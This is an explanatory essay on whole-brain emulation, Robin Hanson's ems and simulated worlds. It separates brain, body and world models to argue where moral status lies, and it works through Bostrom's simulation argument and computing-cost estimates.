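# Emulated minds and simulated worlds: whole-brain emulation, Robin Hanson's ems and moral status

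## What ems, simulated worlds and moral status are

An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, close enough to the original that it would act as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson shortened the word from "brain emulation". Whole-brain emulation would produce ems by scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of its working parts on a computer. Nobody has come close to doing this for a human being, but neuroscientists, economists and philosophers have discussed the idea for decades. It also makes an old philosophical problem practical. If a program remembers a woman's childhood, does her job and objects to being switched off, people will have to decide whether its objections count.

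An em would also need an environment. It might act through a robot in the physical world, or it might live in a simulated world, a computed environment that supplies sensations to a mind and responds to its actions. A modern video game is a rough version. The em and its simulated world would be separate pieces of software, even on a single machine, and much confusion about "simulated people" comes from treating them as one.

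### Hanson's proposal

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked how copying minds into machines, already a staple of science fiction, would change society. He called the copies "uploads" then and "ems" later. He guessed that neuroscientists might learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells, before they understood how the brain as a whole is organised. They would know how each unit's internal state changes when signals arrive from its neighbours. If they could also take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections, they could build a model of the whole brain unit by unit. If the model of each unit were good enough, the whole model should respond to a given input much as the original brain would, though not identically in every detail.

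Hanson argued that a good enough model of each unit exists because ordinary physics and chemistry are finite and local, and because small disturbances do not usually put a brain into a wholly different state. He conceded that the model might be hard to find. He also noted that the physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that exotic effects of quantum gravity matter in the brain, but he thought this extremely unlikely.

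Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software, which means moving a program from one kind of computer to another. A company with a useful program on an obsolete machine can study the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job. Or it can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and run the original program unchanged. Hobbyists do this with home computers of the 1980s. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which recreates the old machine's instructions and timing so well that the original software runs on it unmodified. Whoever writes the emulator has to understand those instructions, but doesn't have to understand the games. Hanson told the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers emulating a brain would similarly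 have to learn how each type of brain cell processes signals, but would not need to know why all that signalling adds up to a person.

The analogy with computer emulation may not hold, because evolution had no reason to give brains the clean boundary that computer makers design between the electronics and the program. That boundary lets an emulator ignore the electronics. Researchers will need experiments to find out whether there is a level of detail below which a brain modeller can safely stop.

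In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Hanson defined an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain and so has that human's mental habits and style. He also assumed that ems would stay mostly opaque to their makers. In a talk of the same title, he said an owner could turn an em on or off, copy it, erase it, and run it fast or slow. The book also allows for a few small tweaks, but nobody could extract one person's musical training and add it to another person's holiday memories.

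Most of the book is about the economy that cheap copies of skilled workers would create. For this, Hanson also assumed that ems would arrive while other forms of artificial intelligence were still less than halfway to human ability. Artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than that, which is a problem for his forecasts because they depend on a long period of demand for em labour. This faster progress makes little difference to the moral questions, because an em built in a world full of clever machines would still be a copy of a human brain, and people would still have to decide how to treat it.

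### Scanning, interpreting and running

The standard technical account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It divides the task of emulating a brain into three capabilities.

Technicians would first have to scan the brain. In current methods, which destroy the brain, they preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under a microscope. The experts at the workshop behind the 2008 study agreed on a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across.

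Software would then have to trace each cell through the pictures, slice by slice, find the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identify each cell's type and estimate how it responds to input. The result would be a database of parts and connections. A computer would then run the model, updating the state of every part from moment to moment using equations for that kind of part. The brain model would also need a body model, virtual or robotic, and surroundings of some kind. Hanson expected in 1994 that an upload with no connection to any world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, although he thought that even crude fingers, eyes or ears might be enough to make life worth living.

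*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete maps of neurons and their connections, called connectomes, only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Connectomes also leave out a lot, because electron microscopes reveal little of the molecular make-up that sets the strength of a synapse. Hanson has guessed that the technologies needed for emulation will be ready within roughly a century. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* gives an earlier date for the first human brain on a computer, within the next few decades, though not the next few years.

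Sandberg and Bostrom stress that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. They write that researchers might learn everything about the components and their interactions and still have no insight into how these produce consciousness or intelligence. This removes a huge obstacle for engineers, but it also matters a great deal for ethics, because researchers could build a working em without a theory for determining whether it feels anything.

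### Three meanings of "simulation"

People who argue about whether a simulation could suffer are often talking about different things, because the word has at least three uses.

In the technical literature on brains, a simulation is a model that matches a system's outward behaviour, by whatever means, while an emulation also reproduces the inner workings that cause the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may capture the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would draw on the memory itself or report that there was none. "Imitation" is a plainer word for the diary model, and it avoids confusion with the other two uses of "simulation".

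A simulation can also be a place, which is how the philosopher David Chalmers uses the word in *Reality+* (2022). The extract published in Nautilus, *Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, explains that you are in a simulation if your senses get their input from it and your movements have their effects there, wherever your brain is. Neo, the hero of the film *The Matrix*, lies in a pod in an unsimulated world, but he lives in a simulation because everything he sees and does goes through it.

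A simulation can also be a person whose brain is a computation. Chalmers calls such a person a pure sim if they live in a simulated world. He uses "biosim" for someone like Neo in *The Matrix*, who has a biological brain connected to a simulated world. An em is by definition modelled on a particular human, but computed people need not be copies of anybody, and Chalmers's arguments about simulated worlds require only that the inhabitants be humanlike.

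An ordinary working day shows how these uses differ. A human accountant wearing a headset works at a desk in a virtual office. Only the office is computed, so if the power fails, she is back in her kitchen. An em at the next desk sees the same carpet and view, but it has no biological body outside the simulation. Hanson told his audience that an em is really something on racks of hardware in a city of hardware. In this case, both the person and the world are computed. A second em spends the day driving a robot around a physical warehouse. It is a computed person in an uncomputed world, and so neither a biosim nor a pure sim. In the virtual city outside the office windows, trams run all night with nobody connected and no brain model running, so the city is a simulated world with no one in it.

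The simulated building might also have a receptionist who greets visitors from a script. The receptionist is a scripted character, a figure that imitates a person but is driven by a simple program with no brain model behind it. Visitors may find the receptionist livelier than the em at the desk, who is busy and would like to be left alone, so appearances inside the world are a poor guide to which figures have minds. The description "just a simulation" is true of the carpet, the receptionist and the em, so it doesn't help determine which of them could be harmed.

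### Consciousness, moral status and substrate independence

Being conscious here means having experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing colours or tasting coffee. Philosophers often say that there is something it is like to be a conscious being. There is presumably nothing it is like to be a spreadsheet. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence and from being awake and responsive, and it is hard to check from the outside. Hanson recognised this difficulty for his own proposal in 1994, when he wrote that some people would doubt that a brain model felt anything at all. But a faithful copy of a feeling person's brain would behave exactly as a feeling person does, and Hanson expected that many others would accept this behaviour as a sign of real feeling.

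A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who smashes a violin may wrong its owner but not the violin. Moral status differs from legal standing, which a company can have without being thought to feel pain. Moral status also doesn't determine what a being is owed, because the interests of others can outweigh its own.

Consciousness and moral status are connected, though philosophers disagree about how closely. Closer to Truth's *Bostrom’s Computational Functionalism* quotes Bostrom's view that an entity's moral status depends "at least in part" on whether it is conscious, and to what degree. This allows for other grounds, such as having goals or relationships. But most people readily accept that if something can suffer, its suffering matters, which is why much of the debate about ems is about consciousness.

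That debate depends on substrate independence, the claim that a mind can run on any material, or substrate, that has the right organisation. The substrate of human minds is living neurons. In *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom describes the claim in terms of conscious minds, which on this view could in principle run on some other computational substrate as well as on carbon-based neurons. The claim implies that being made of silicon does not by itself rule out having a mind. It does not imply that every chatbot or brain model has one, and it leaves open what the right organisation is.

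Sandberg and Bostrom say an emulation could behave like a particular person, and even do that person's job, without any strong metaphysical claim being true. Only the further claim that the emulation has experiences like the original's requires what philosophers call "multiple realizability", the assumption that experience can occur in a different material. They add that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for this assumption. That seems too quick. If Hanson is right, a faithful em would act as if it felt whether or not it did, so we can hardly tell from its behaviour alone.

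Many philosophers reject the claim or the arguments for it. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers* (2025), Peter Godfrey-Smith disputes Chalmers's statements about perfect simulations of actual people, because Chalmers uses them as premises when he argues that computed beings could have human experience. Nobody has settled the question, and readers who feel sure of either answer are probably a little overconfident.

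### The order of the questions

Our moral obligations to whatever a computer is running therefore depend on several separate questions. It helps to take them in order, because the answer to one affects what we need to ask next.

It makes sense to begin by identifying which parts of the system are minds, which are bodies and which are scenery. If the system contains only scenery and scripted characters, there is no em whose moral status needs considering. Someone who vandalises the virtual city may then wrong its owner or its human visitors, but probably no one else.

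Someone has to check that a brain model is faithful to the original. If it is not, nobody can argue that it feels what the original would have felt, or trust it to speak for that person, but it may still matter morally. Hanson wrote of "proto-uploads", models that get some important detail wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, and he expected most of them to go mad or attempt suicide. The moral question therefore remains when a model is unfaithful, and it is harder to answer because it concerns a damaged or unfamiliar mind rather than a familiar human one.

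The next question is whether an em is conscious. If even a faithful em has no experiences, it has no moral claim of its own on any view that bases moral status on experience, however well it argues for one. Society would still have to live with convincing workers whom many people believed to be in pain, but the problem would be about human beliefs and institutions.

Whether the em is the same person as the original is a separate question from whether it has moral status. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so a volunteer has good reason to ask whether they would survive the procedure. If the em were not the same person, the volunteer would have died, but this would not lower the em's moral status. If conscious, the em would be a new person with somebody else's memories. Sandberg and Bostrom keep these points separate in their list of success criteria, which has different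 entries for an emulation that is recognisably a particular individual's brain at work, one that has experiences, and one that continues the original person. They leave experience and identity out of their technical study as too poorly understood and too hard to test.

The next question is how to count ems. An em is a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it twice or a million times, or at a thousand times human speed. Whether two identical copies count as one person or two would hardly matter if copying stayed rare, but Hanson predicts that most ems will be temporary copies that end after a short task. In that world, the rule for counting could outweigh every other consideration. The last question is whether people may pause an em, copy it, delete it or rewrite the world around it, because the answer depends on all the earlier ones.

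## Separating the mind, the body and the world in a running system

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of whole-brain emulation includes an engineering drawing with separate programs for the brain, the body and the surroundings. The drawing can help identify which parts of a running system are minds. Sandberg and Bostrom were asking what engineers would have to build and left ethics out, which makes the drawing more useful here because they didn't place its boundaries to favour a moral conclusion.

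### Three programs and the signals between them

The brain model is the main part. It computes each new state of the emulated brain from the last one and also covers closely linked systems such as brain chemistry. It sends out motor signals, which a living brain would send towards the muscles, and takes in sensory signals. It may also take in information about the body, such as blood glucose levels.

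The body model turns motor signals into muscle contractions or, in a cruder version, directly into movements. It also tracks the body's position and internal state and sends sensory signals back to the brain model. The world model tracks the surroundings, calculates how the body's actions change them, and supplies the sights, sounds and collisions that the body model converts into nerve signals.

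Suppose an em picks up a cup of tea that is too hot. The brain model sends motor signals, and the body model closes a hand. The world model records that the fingers are touching a surface at 70 degrees. The body model then activates heat and pain receptors in the fingertips, which send signals to the brain model, and the em puts the cup down. If anybody feels pain here, it depends on what happens in the brain model. The cup's temperature is a number in the world model, and the firing of the receptors is a number in the body model. Sandberg and Bostrom would produce pain this way, by activating receptors when forces or temperatures get too high. They add that designers may not need to reproduce the pain of inflammation.

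A fourth program manages the other three. Sandberg and Bostrom call it the exoself, a word they borrow from the novelist Greg Egan. It shares out computing power, makes backups, collects diagnostic data and keeps intruders out.

Engineers could also give the em a hardware body. The body model would then only have to translate between neural activity and physical signals, and the physical world would replace the world model. The hardware could be a robot or a biological body fitted with nerve interfaces, and the computer that runs the brain model would not have to be inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined the same arrangement with a living brain in his 1978 story *Where Am I?*. His brain stays in a vat in Houston, connected by radio to his body, which goes a mile underground at Tulsa to fetch a radioactive warhead. The course outline *Dan Dennett, Where Am I?* compares this to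 moving the brain an inch over in the skull and stretching the nerves. A very crude version with a computed nervous system already exists. Smithsonian magazine's *We’ve Put a Worm’s Mind in a Lego Robot’s Body* describes it, although the title overstates what is only a model of a roundworm's wiring.

Operators can reach an em through any of the three models. They can put an object in the world model for the em to find. They can use the body model to add text to its field of view, much as augmented-reality glasses do. Or they can feed signals straight into the brain model, which Sandberg and Bostrom compare to brain stimulation or simulated drugs. Most people see a large moral difference between showing someone a picture and drugging them, and the same difference would apply to ems.

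### Why a brain model needs input

A computer could keep running a brain model that had no body or world, but the emulated person would probably soon deteriorate. Sandberg and Bostrom cite 1966 work by Zubek and Macneill as evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

An em with no input would be worse off than people in sensory deprivation experiments, who can still feel the bed, their own breathing and, after a while, hunger. A brain model without a body model would get none of these sensations. Hanson guessed in 1994 that an upload in this position would go mad. That may be a little too confident, since nobody has tried it, but the human evidence points that way.

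How long an interruption lasts for an em depends on the em's speed. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, would live through three days in a little over four minutes, so a network fault that a technician fixes in that time could be a long ordeal for the em. Pausing the brain model as soon as its input fails would prevent this, because a paused em doesn't live through the gap.

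It is less clear how good the input must be. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body or world, which gives the brain model enough of the right information to function and act, from a convincing one, which the em could hardly tell from the original. They thought the graphics and physics engines of 2008 might already be adequate for testing, even though these covered little more than sight and sound. A human might adapt to such a world but would probably find it confining. They estimate that convincing all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, which they regard as tiny compared with what the brain model needs. If they are right, anyone with enough computing power to run an em could also give it a convincing world.

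Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether a faithful emulation needs its original body. Some researchers think it may, because motor skills fit particular limbs and muscles. Others think any working feedback loop would do, because people lose limbs, and even have the sense organs of the inner ear replaced, without losing their memories or becoming someone else. This second view holds only if the brain model can learn and adapt as a living brain does.

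### Biosims, pure sims and empty worlds

The brain, the body and the surroundings can each be physical or simulated on a computer. The main combinations differ in what happens when the connection between a mind and its surroundings breaks.

| Case | What runs the mind | What supplies the surroundings | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosim | A living brain | A world model | The person loses the simulated world but still has a brain and body outside it |
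| Pure sim, such as an em in a virtual city | A brain model | A world model | The em runs on without input, and deteriorates unless someone pauses or reconnects it |
| Em in a robot body | A brain model | The physical world, through the robot's sensors | The em is cut off in the same way, but could use another robot or a virtual body |
| Simulated world with nobody in it | Nothing | A world model | There is no one inside to be affected |

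In an interview with Nautilus, Chalmers contrasted Neo with Agent Smith, the program that hunts him in *The Matrix*. Neo is a biosim, with a biological brain connected to the simulation. Agent Smith is a pure sim, whose brain is also simulated and may run on the same computer as the simulated world. Chalmers uses this difference to argue that someone who believes only living tissue can be conscious can infer from their own consciousness that they are not a pure sim, though they could still be a biosim.

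In *Innocence Lost* (2002), the philosopher Barry Dainton counts an experience as simulated if someone produces it in a controlled way and by non-standard means. This definition depends only on how the experience arises, so the person having it could be in a virtual world or the real one. Dainton notes that the holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager* leads a virtual life in the real world. An em driving a warehouse robot would do the same.

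Dainton calls a simulation "hard" if it acts directly on a living brain and "soft" if it comes from software running on a computer. Neo's life in The Matrix is a hard simulation, and an em's life is a soft one. In a complete simulation, every part of the experience is artificial. In a partial simulation, only some parts are. For example, the surroundings may be artificial while the person keeps their own memories and character. Dainton also imagines the reverse, in which someone wakes up in their own body and bedroom with Napoleon's memories, beliefs and personality.

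His other distinctions concern who is in control and who else is there:

- In an active simulation, people's actions come from their own psychology. In a passive one, the program settles every experience in advance, including what feel like free decisions.
- People can enter a simulation with their original psychology, or the operators can give them a replacement.
- A communal simulation has several subjects in it. An individual simulation has only one, and the other people whom this subject seems to meet are part of the scenery.

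These three distinctions, together with the one between hard and soft, give sixteen kinds of simulated life. Dainton reduces them to twelve because he thinks a passive simulation cannot be truly communal. Its inhabitants might have coordinated hallucinations of one another but could not affect one another.

Passive lives fit badly into Sandberg and Bostrom's diagram because one program supplies both the view from the window and the decision to look out of it. Dainton allows that the subject of such a life may have no real psychology underneath. But he still describes a stream of consciousness, and if there is one, someone is having it. So anyone looking for the brain model needs to find the process that produces the experience.

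### Why moral status follows the brain model

With the parts separated, the argument about moral status is short:

1. A thing has moral status only if it is a subject, meaning that its life can go well or badly for it.
2. A world model is not a subject. It consists of a list of objects and some rules for updating them, and nothing is good or bad for the list.
3. So replacing, pausing or deleting a world model matters morally only through its effects on subjects, such as the people who live there, visit or own it.
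4. A brain model, if it is conscious, does give rise to a subject. So replacing, pausing or deleting it may harm someone directly, even if everything around it stays the same.

The last step depends heavily on its "if", which nothing in the system design can remove. The design shows only where to look. Chalmers gives one reason to look there. He told Nautilus that consciousness is what really matters morally, and that a being without it has a moral status like a rock's.

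One objection to the second step is that a sufficiently elaborate world model could itself be conscious. On some theories perhaps it could, but it would then be a mind as well as a place, and the fourth step would apply to it. Another objection is that some places are worth preserving for their own sake. People feel this about cathedrals and old forests, and they might come to feel it about a virtual city that took thirty years to build. This may be a good reason not to delete the city, but it doesn't show that the city is conscious.

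The third step only identifies who suffers the loss when a world is damaged or deleted, and does not permit an operator to do anything at all to that world. An em that has spent forty subjective years in one town has a house, a job and a favourite bench there, and deleting the town while the em sleeps could be one of the worst things that ever happens to it. Neighbours with brain models of their own are not part of the world, so the step does not justify deleting them along with the houses.

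We can test the argument by holding the brain model fixed and changing the rest. Suppose that an em is halfway through a complaint about its working hours when the operators replace its virtual office with a beach. It will be startled and may need time to adjust, but it has the same memories and the same grievance, so it is still owed an answer if it was owed one before. Hanson forecasts much more extreme changes. He expects that faster ems would find smaller bodies natural to control, and that a kilo-em's physical body would be about a millimetre tall. It would be odd to think that moving into such a body made an em's interests matter less.

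*The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) does something like this with fruit flies, though it makes no claim about what flies feel. It took the wiring of one female and one male fly and ran each as a network of about 160,000 simple model neurons connected to a simulated body. It then kept the wiring fixed and changed the simulated muscles and motors that moved the joints. A reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of 40 settings. Walking speed, with an added controller doing the walking, varied from under 5 to 14 millimetres per second depending on the muscles or motors used. Some of what an observer sees therefore comes from the nervous system and some from the body, so an em that moves slowly and clumsily may just have a poor body.

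The brain model can also change while the simulated world stays the same. If a technician replaces the em in the office with a script that answers the same emails, colleagues may notice nothing for weeks. But if the em was conscious, a conscious being is gone. Dennett's story describes a subtler swap, in a passage reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout. Technicians build a computer duplicate of his brain and send it the same incoming signals as the original. The two give identical outputs for days and even weeks, so nobody could tell from the body's behaviour which one was controlling it. Whether the duplicate has a mind depends on the duplicate itself and can't be determined by watching the body.

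Some apparent changes to a simulated world are actually changes to a mind. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, discusses the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example of a simulation that contains a single city. People who cross the city limits vanish, and when they return they have false memories of a trip. To keep the world this small, the operators have to intervene on a person, by stopping the traveller's brain model and then rewriting it.

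People who confuse the mind, the body and the world in a running system may dismiss a mind as "only a simulation", treat scenery as if it had interests, or think a life is worthless because a computer produces its surroundings.

People in a simulated world may still be conscious, so the simulation of their surroundings isn't enough reason to dismiss them. Neo, for example, has a biological brain. An em's brain is computed too, but that doesn't settle whether the em is conscious. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill five sims to save one human, because he expects a simulated human brain to be conscious in much the way ours are. Someone who disagrees needs a theory of consciousness that rules out such consciousness in a simulated brain.

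It can be easy to mistake simulated scenery for something that suffers, because parts of a system can produce data labelled as pain when nobody is there to feel it. Engineers might test the seat belts in a virtual car by running a body model with no brain model attached. The body's pain receptors would fire in every crash and fill a log with pain signals that nobody received. But if a visitor weeps over a burnt virtual forest, the visitor's grief counts morally, even though the trees were not harmed.

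People who think a simulated life is worthless often have in mind the experience machine, an imaginary device described by the philosopher Robert Nozick that gives users whatever experiences they like. Most people say they would not plug in permanently. Dainton accepts this but points out that the machine offers only passive, solitary lives, whereas people in an active communal simulation make their own choices and deal with other conscious beings. He sees no reason why such lives should be much less valuable because they lack a material environment, if no one can detect the difference. Chalmers thinks that life in a simulation can be roughly as good as life outside one. I would add that a life can be worth protecting even if it is somewhat worse than another.

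### When part of the mind lies outside the brain model

Some of what belongs to the em's mind may lie outside the program labelled "brain model", contrary to the assumption made so far. The spinal cord does some learning of its own, and the circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation of the brain alone would lose whatever bodily control the person had learned in the cord. A generic cord might adapt to the new brain, but this could take months of subjective time, and the virtual body would be more or less paralysed until then.

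They doubt that this would threaten anyone's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were. Engineers could also avoid the problem by scanning the spinal cord. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly one for every ten thousand in the brain, so including it would add almost no work.

The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes how the control of a fly's behaviour is also spread out. The wiring that Muñoz Arias used included the nerve cord but did not produce walking on six legs or stable flight, so engineered controllers had to supply both. Such additions can hide where an ability comes from. Muñoz Arias rebuilt a simulated fly published by Minnick and colleagues, and it reached about 23 of 32 food sources. With a hand-written steering rule switched off, it reached about two, no better than a random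 walk. The network contributed only a single number to the rule. When Muñoz Arias fixed that number, a scrambled network found food as well as the intact one.

Early ems may well need similar patches. Removing a patch that steadies an em's walk would disable the em. A patch that covered gaps in its conversation would be more troubling, because friends might be responding to the patch and not to the em.

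Body chemistry is harder to place. Hormones come largely from glands outside the brain, so a programmer might reasonably put them in the body model, but they also affect mood, drives and attention. If someone deleted the hormone component, the em might become listless or frightened even if nothing around it had changed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the chemistry to be fairly easy to model, with perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds that mostly change no faster than once a second, so there would be little excuse for leaving it out. An operator who altered it would be doing something close to drugging the em, whether the code was in the brain model or the body model.

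Bodies can also affect brains without nerves or hormones. Godfrey-Smith doubts that a biosim could have a proper hot shower or skateboard crash. Chalmers takes the worry to be that the brain itself may have to get warm or be shaken, not just receive signals about warmth and motion. He thinks an advanced simulator could find ways around this for a biosim. For a pure sim, the programmers would simulate a warm brain. The brain model would then need temperature and jolts as inputs, along with sight and touch.

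Memory is the clearest case for ignoring the labels. Dainton imagines brain implants that back up a person's thoughts and experiences to a computer file for later recall. Suppose an em's designers stored its childhood memories in an outside database, and the brain model fetched each one when needed. Someone clearing disk space could then harm the em by deleting those memories, without changing the brain model. A generic supply of hormones might replace a missing gland, and a generic spinal cord might work after some practice, but nothing generic can replace a particular person's memories. The argument for protection therefore covers the database, because of what the database does for the em.

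A simulation could also run without separate programs for the brain, body and world. Sandberg and Bostrom's design has a brain model that someone can pause or copy on its own. Chalmers also considers perfect simulations, which compute the physics of a whole universe. A brain and a chair in such a universe would both consist of simulated particles, and the same rules would update both. They would still differ, as brains and chairs do in the physical world, where they also obey the same laws. But the brain would have no file of its own, so an operator who wanted to delete only the surroundings would first have to work out which particles made up the people.

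## Finding out whether a simulated world contains anyone

Someone who takes over a running simulated world may have no diagram of its parts and no designer to ask. Builders have good reasons to fill a world with fake people, so its streets may be crowded even if no brain model is running any of them. A program that displays only a column of forecasts could, in principle, contain a person, who might have got there by accident.

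### Extras

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) advised people how to behave if they suspected that their world was a simulation. Some of the advice is playful (be entertaining, and keep the famous people around you happy), but it rests on the serious point that simulating everything in full detail would take an enormous amount of computation. Engineers therefore vary the detail. For example, a program that models a vibrating aircraft wing does finer calculations where the wing bends more.

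Hanson expected the builders of simulated worlds to limit the number of people they simulated in the same way. He imagined a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, created for one guest from the future. At first the program might include only the people in the building and perhaps a few others visible from it. If the guest went for a walk, the program might erase the partygoers and create people on the street.

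People far from the action could be simpler still. The program might generate their behaviour at random from statistics, or replay records of people from earlier simulations. Some figures in a crowd might run on very simple programs that make them wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. These extras are scripted characters, and they need little computing power because nobody talks to them for long.

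Hanson concluded that people who might be in a simulation should care somewhat less about others, since some of the others may be fake. At most, this justifies caring less about a person in proportion to the chance that they are fake, and that chance is presumably much lower for an old friend than for a face in a stadium. A simulated party that ends when one guest steps outside is more troubling than a stadium crowd of fakes, because if the partygoers had minds, the program ended all their lives.

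In his later work on ems, Hanson adds that active, intelligent characters are usually too expensive to include in ems' virtual worlds. This is probably because, in his scenario, only an em can match a human in conversation, and almost all wages settle within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. An intelligent barman in a virtual bar would therefore cost about as much as an employee. A visitor to Hanson's city could probably tell whether a barman was an em or a script by talking to him. But language models can already hold a good conversation, so conversational ability is now much weaker evidence that a barman is an em.

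### The cost of a mind and the cost of a world

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) gathered rough estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a person. He calculated about 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second for the brain, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. A lower estimate of about 10^14 came from scaling up a piece of retina whose function researchers had already reproduced on a computer. The human senses together take in at most about 10^8 bits per second, so Bostrom concluded that simulating their input would take very little computing power compared with simulating the cortex.

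The two figures are not directly comparable, because an operation is a step of calculation and a bit is a unit of information. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of a hundred million to a billion, but this doesn't show how much more computation a mind needs than its surroundings. The sensory figure measures how much data reaches the person, not the computation needed to produce it. Playing back a recording takes hardly any calculation per bit, while working out how light bends through a glass of water may take thousands of operations.

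Simulating the world would take as much computation as simulating the mind if each bit took 100 million to a billion operations to produce. Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated that convincing all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, or a few million per bit. That is at most a few per cent of the computation the brain needs on Bostrom's main figures, but several times what it needs on the low estimate from the retina. Minds therefore probably take more computation than the world around them, but by a smaller margin than the first comparison suggests.

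An uninhabited simulated world could use more computing power than an inhabited one if its scenery were detailed enough. Bostrom thinks nobody could simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. Even a small uninhabited region at that level of detail might use more computing power than a city full of ems.

Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He multiplied 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The product is about ten times larger than he wrote, but he allowed for errors of several orders of magnitude. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, so on the corrected figures it could simulate all those lives in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. The estimate leaves out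 rivers, weather and furniture because Bostrom expected brains to require most of the computation.

An operator can use the computing load to set a rough upper limit on the number of minds. If a brain needs 10^16 operations per second, a computer that performs 10^18 can run at most a hundred minds at human speed, even if the simulated town has ten thousand residents. This limit depends on the estimate for one brain, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A heavy load doesn't show that anyone is there, since a weather model can also keep a supercomputer busy.

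A light computing load is also inconclusive, because an em might be running slowly. Hanson expects the cost of an em to stay proportional to its speed down to about a millionth of human speed. At that speed, an em would take more than eleven days to live through one second and would need only 10^10 to 10^11 operations per second, which a laptop can manage. Memory use is a better clue in such cases. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives the example of an em that runs twice as fast as another and needs about twice as much computing power but around the same amount of memory. But a full disk may hold only backups, since Hanson thinks ems could afford to archive themselves every five subjective minutes.

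### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom used his cost estimates in an argument about our own situation. He calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physical laws and limits on materials and energy allow. An "ancestor-simulation" is a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. Bostrom argues that at least one of these three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at a human level of technology survive to become posthuman.
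2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The argument rests on a short formula. Let *p* be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *i* the fraction of those that are interested, and *n* the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs. The share of people who live in simulations is then

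*s* = (*p* × *i* × *n*) / (*p* × *i* × *n* + 1)

If only one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, only one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then *p* × *i* × *n* is 100, and *s* is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Bostrom expects *n* to be enormous because posthuman civilisations would have so much computing power, so *s* will be close to one unless *p* or *i* is close to zero.

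Bostrom then argues that if a fraction *x* of all people with human experiences are in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are should be *x*. He compares this to a harmless stretch of DNA that a known percentage of the population carries. Until you take a test, your confidence that you carry it should equal that percentage.

Bostrom assumes that each ancestor-simulation contains as many people as lived in an original civilisation before it became posthuman, so the number of people cancels out of his formula. If the average simulation has *h* conscious people and an original civilisation had *H*, the share of people who live in simulations becomes (*p* × *i* × *n* × *h*) / (*p* × *i* × *n* × *h* + *H*). If every figure in every simulation is a scripted character, *h* is zero and so is the share, however many simulations are running.

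Bostrom therefore assumes substrate independence. He needs only a modest version, in which a computer would produce experience if it reproduced the brain's processes in enough detail, perhaps down to individual synapses. He does not assume that behaving like a human is enough. In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers objects that Bostrom makes this an assumption but lists the risk of extinction among the alternatives in his conclusion. Chalmers would add the alternative that conscious simulated people are impossible, along with several other things that might prevent such people from outnumbering everyone else.

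Others doubt that anyone would want to run such simulations. Hanson told Horgan that he probably isn't living in a simulation, because people today spend very little time simulating typical farmers or foragers and he doubts that people in the future will be much more interested in us. Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks what the point of running large numbers of these simulations would be. Chalmers replies that scientists would have the same reasons to run simulations as they have now, and might simulate many universes with different laws to see what is possible. Bostrom thought we should divide our confidence roughly evenly between the three propositions.

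### Shortcut simulations

Builders need shortcuts to simulate a world with limited computing power. Bostrom points out that they only have to stop the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope. If an inhabitant did notice a mistake, the builders could edit that person's brain state or rewind the simulation a few seconds and run it again.

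Chalmers gives the example of a bowl of ice. If nobody looks at it for a day, the program may need only a simple model that gives the temperature of the water afterwards. If someone watches the ice melt, the program needs more detail, and far more if someone films it for scientific analysis. A hurricane is risky to fake because it leaves widespread traces that people could study later.

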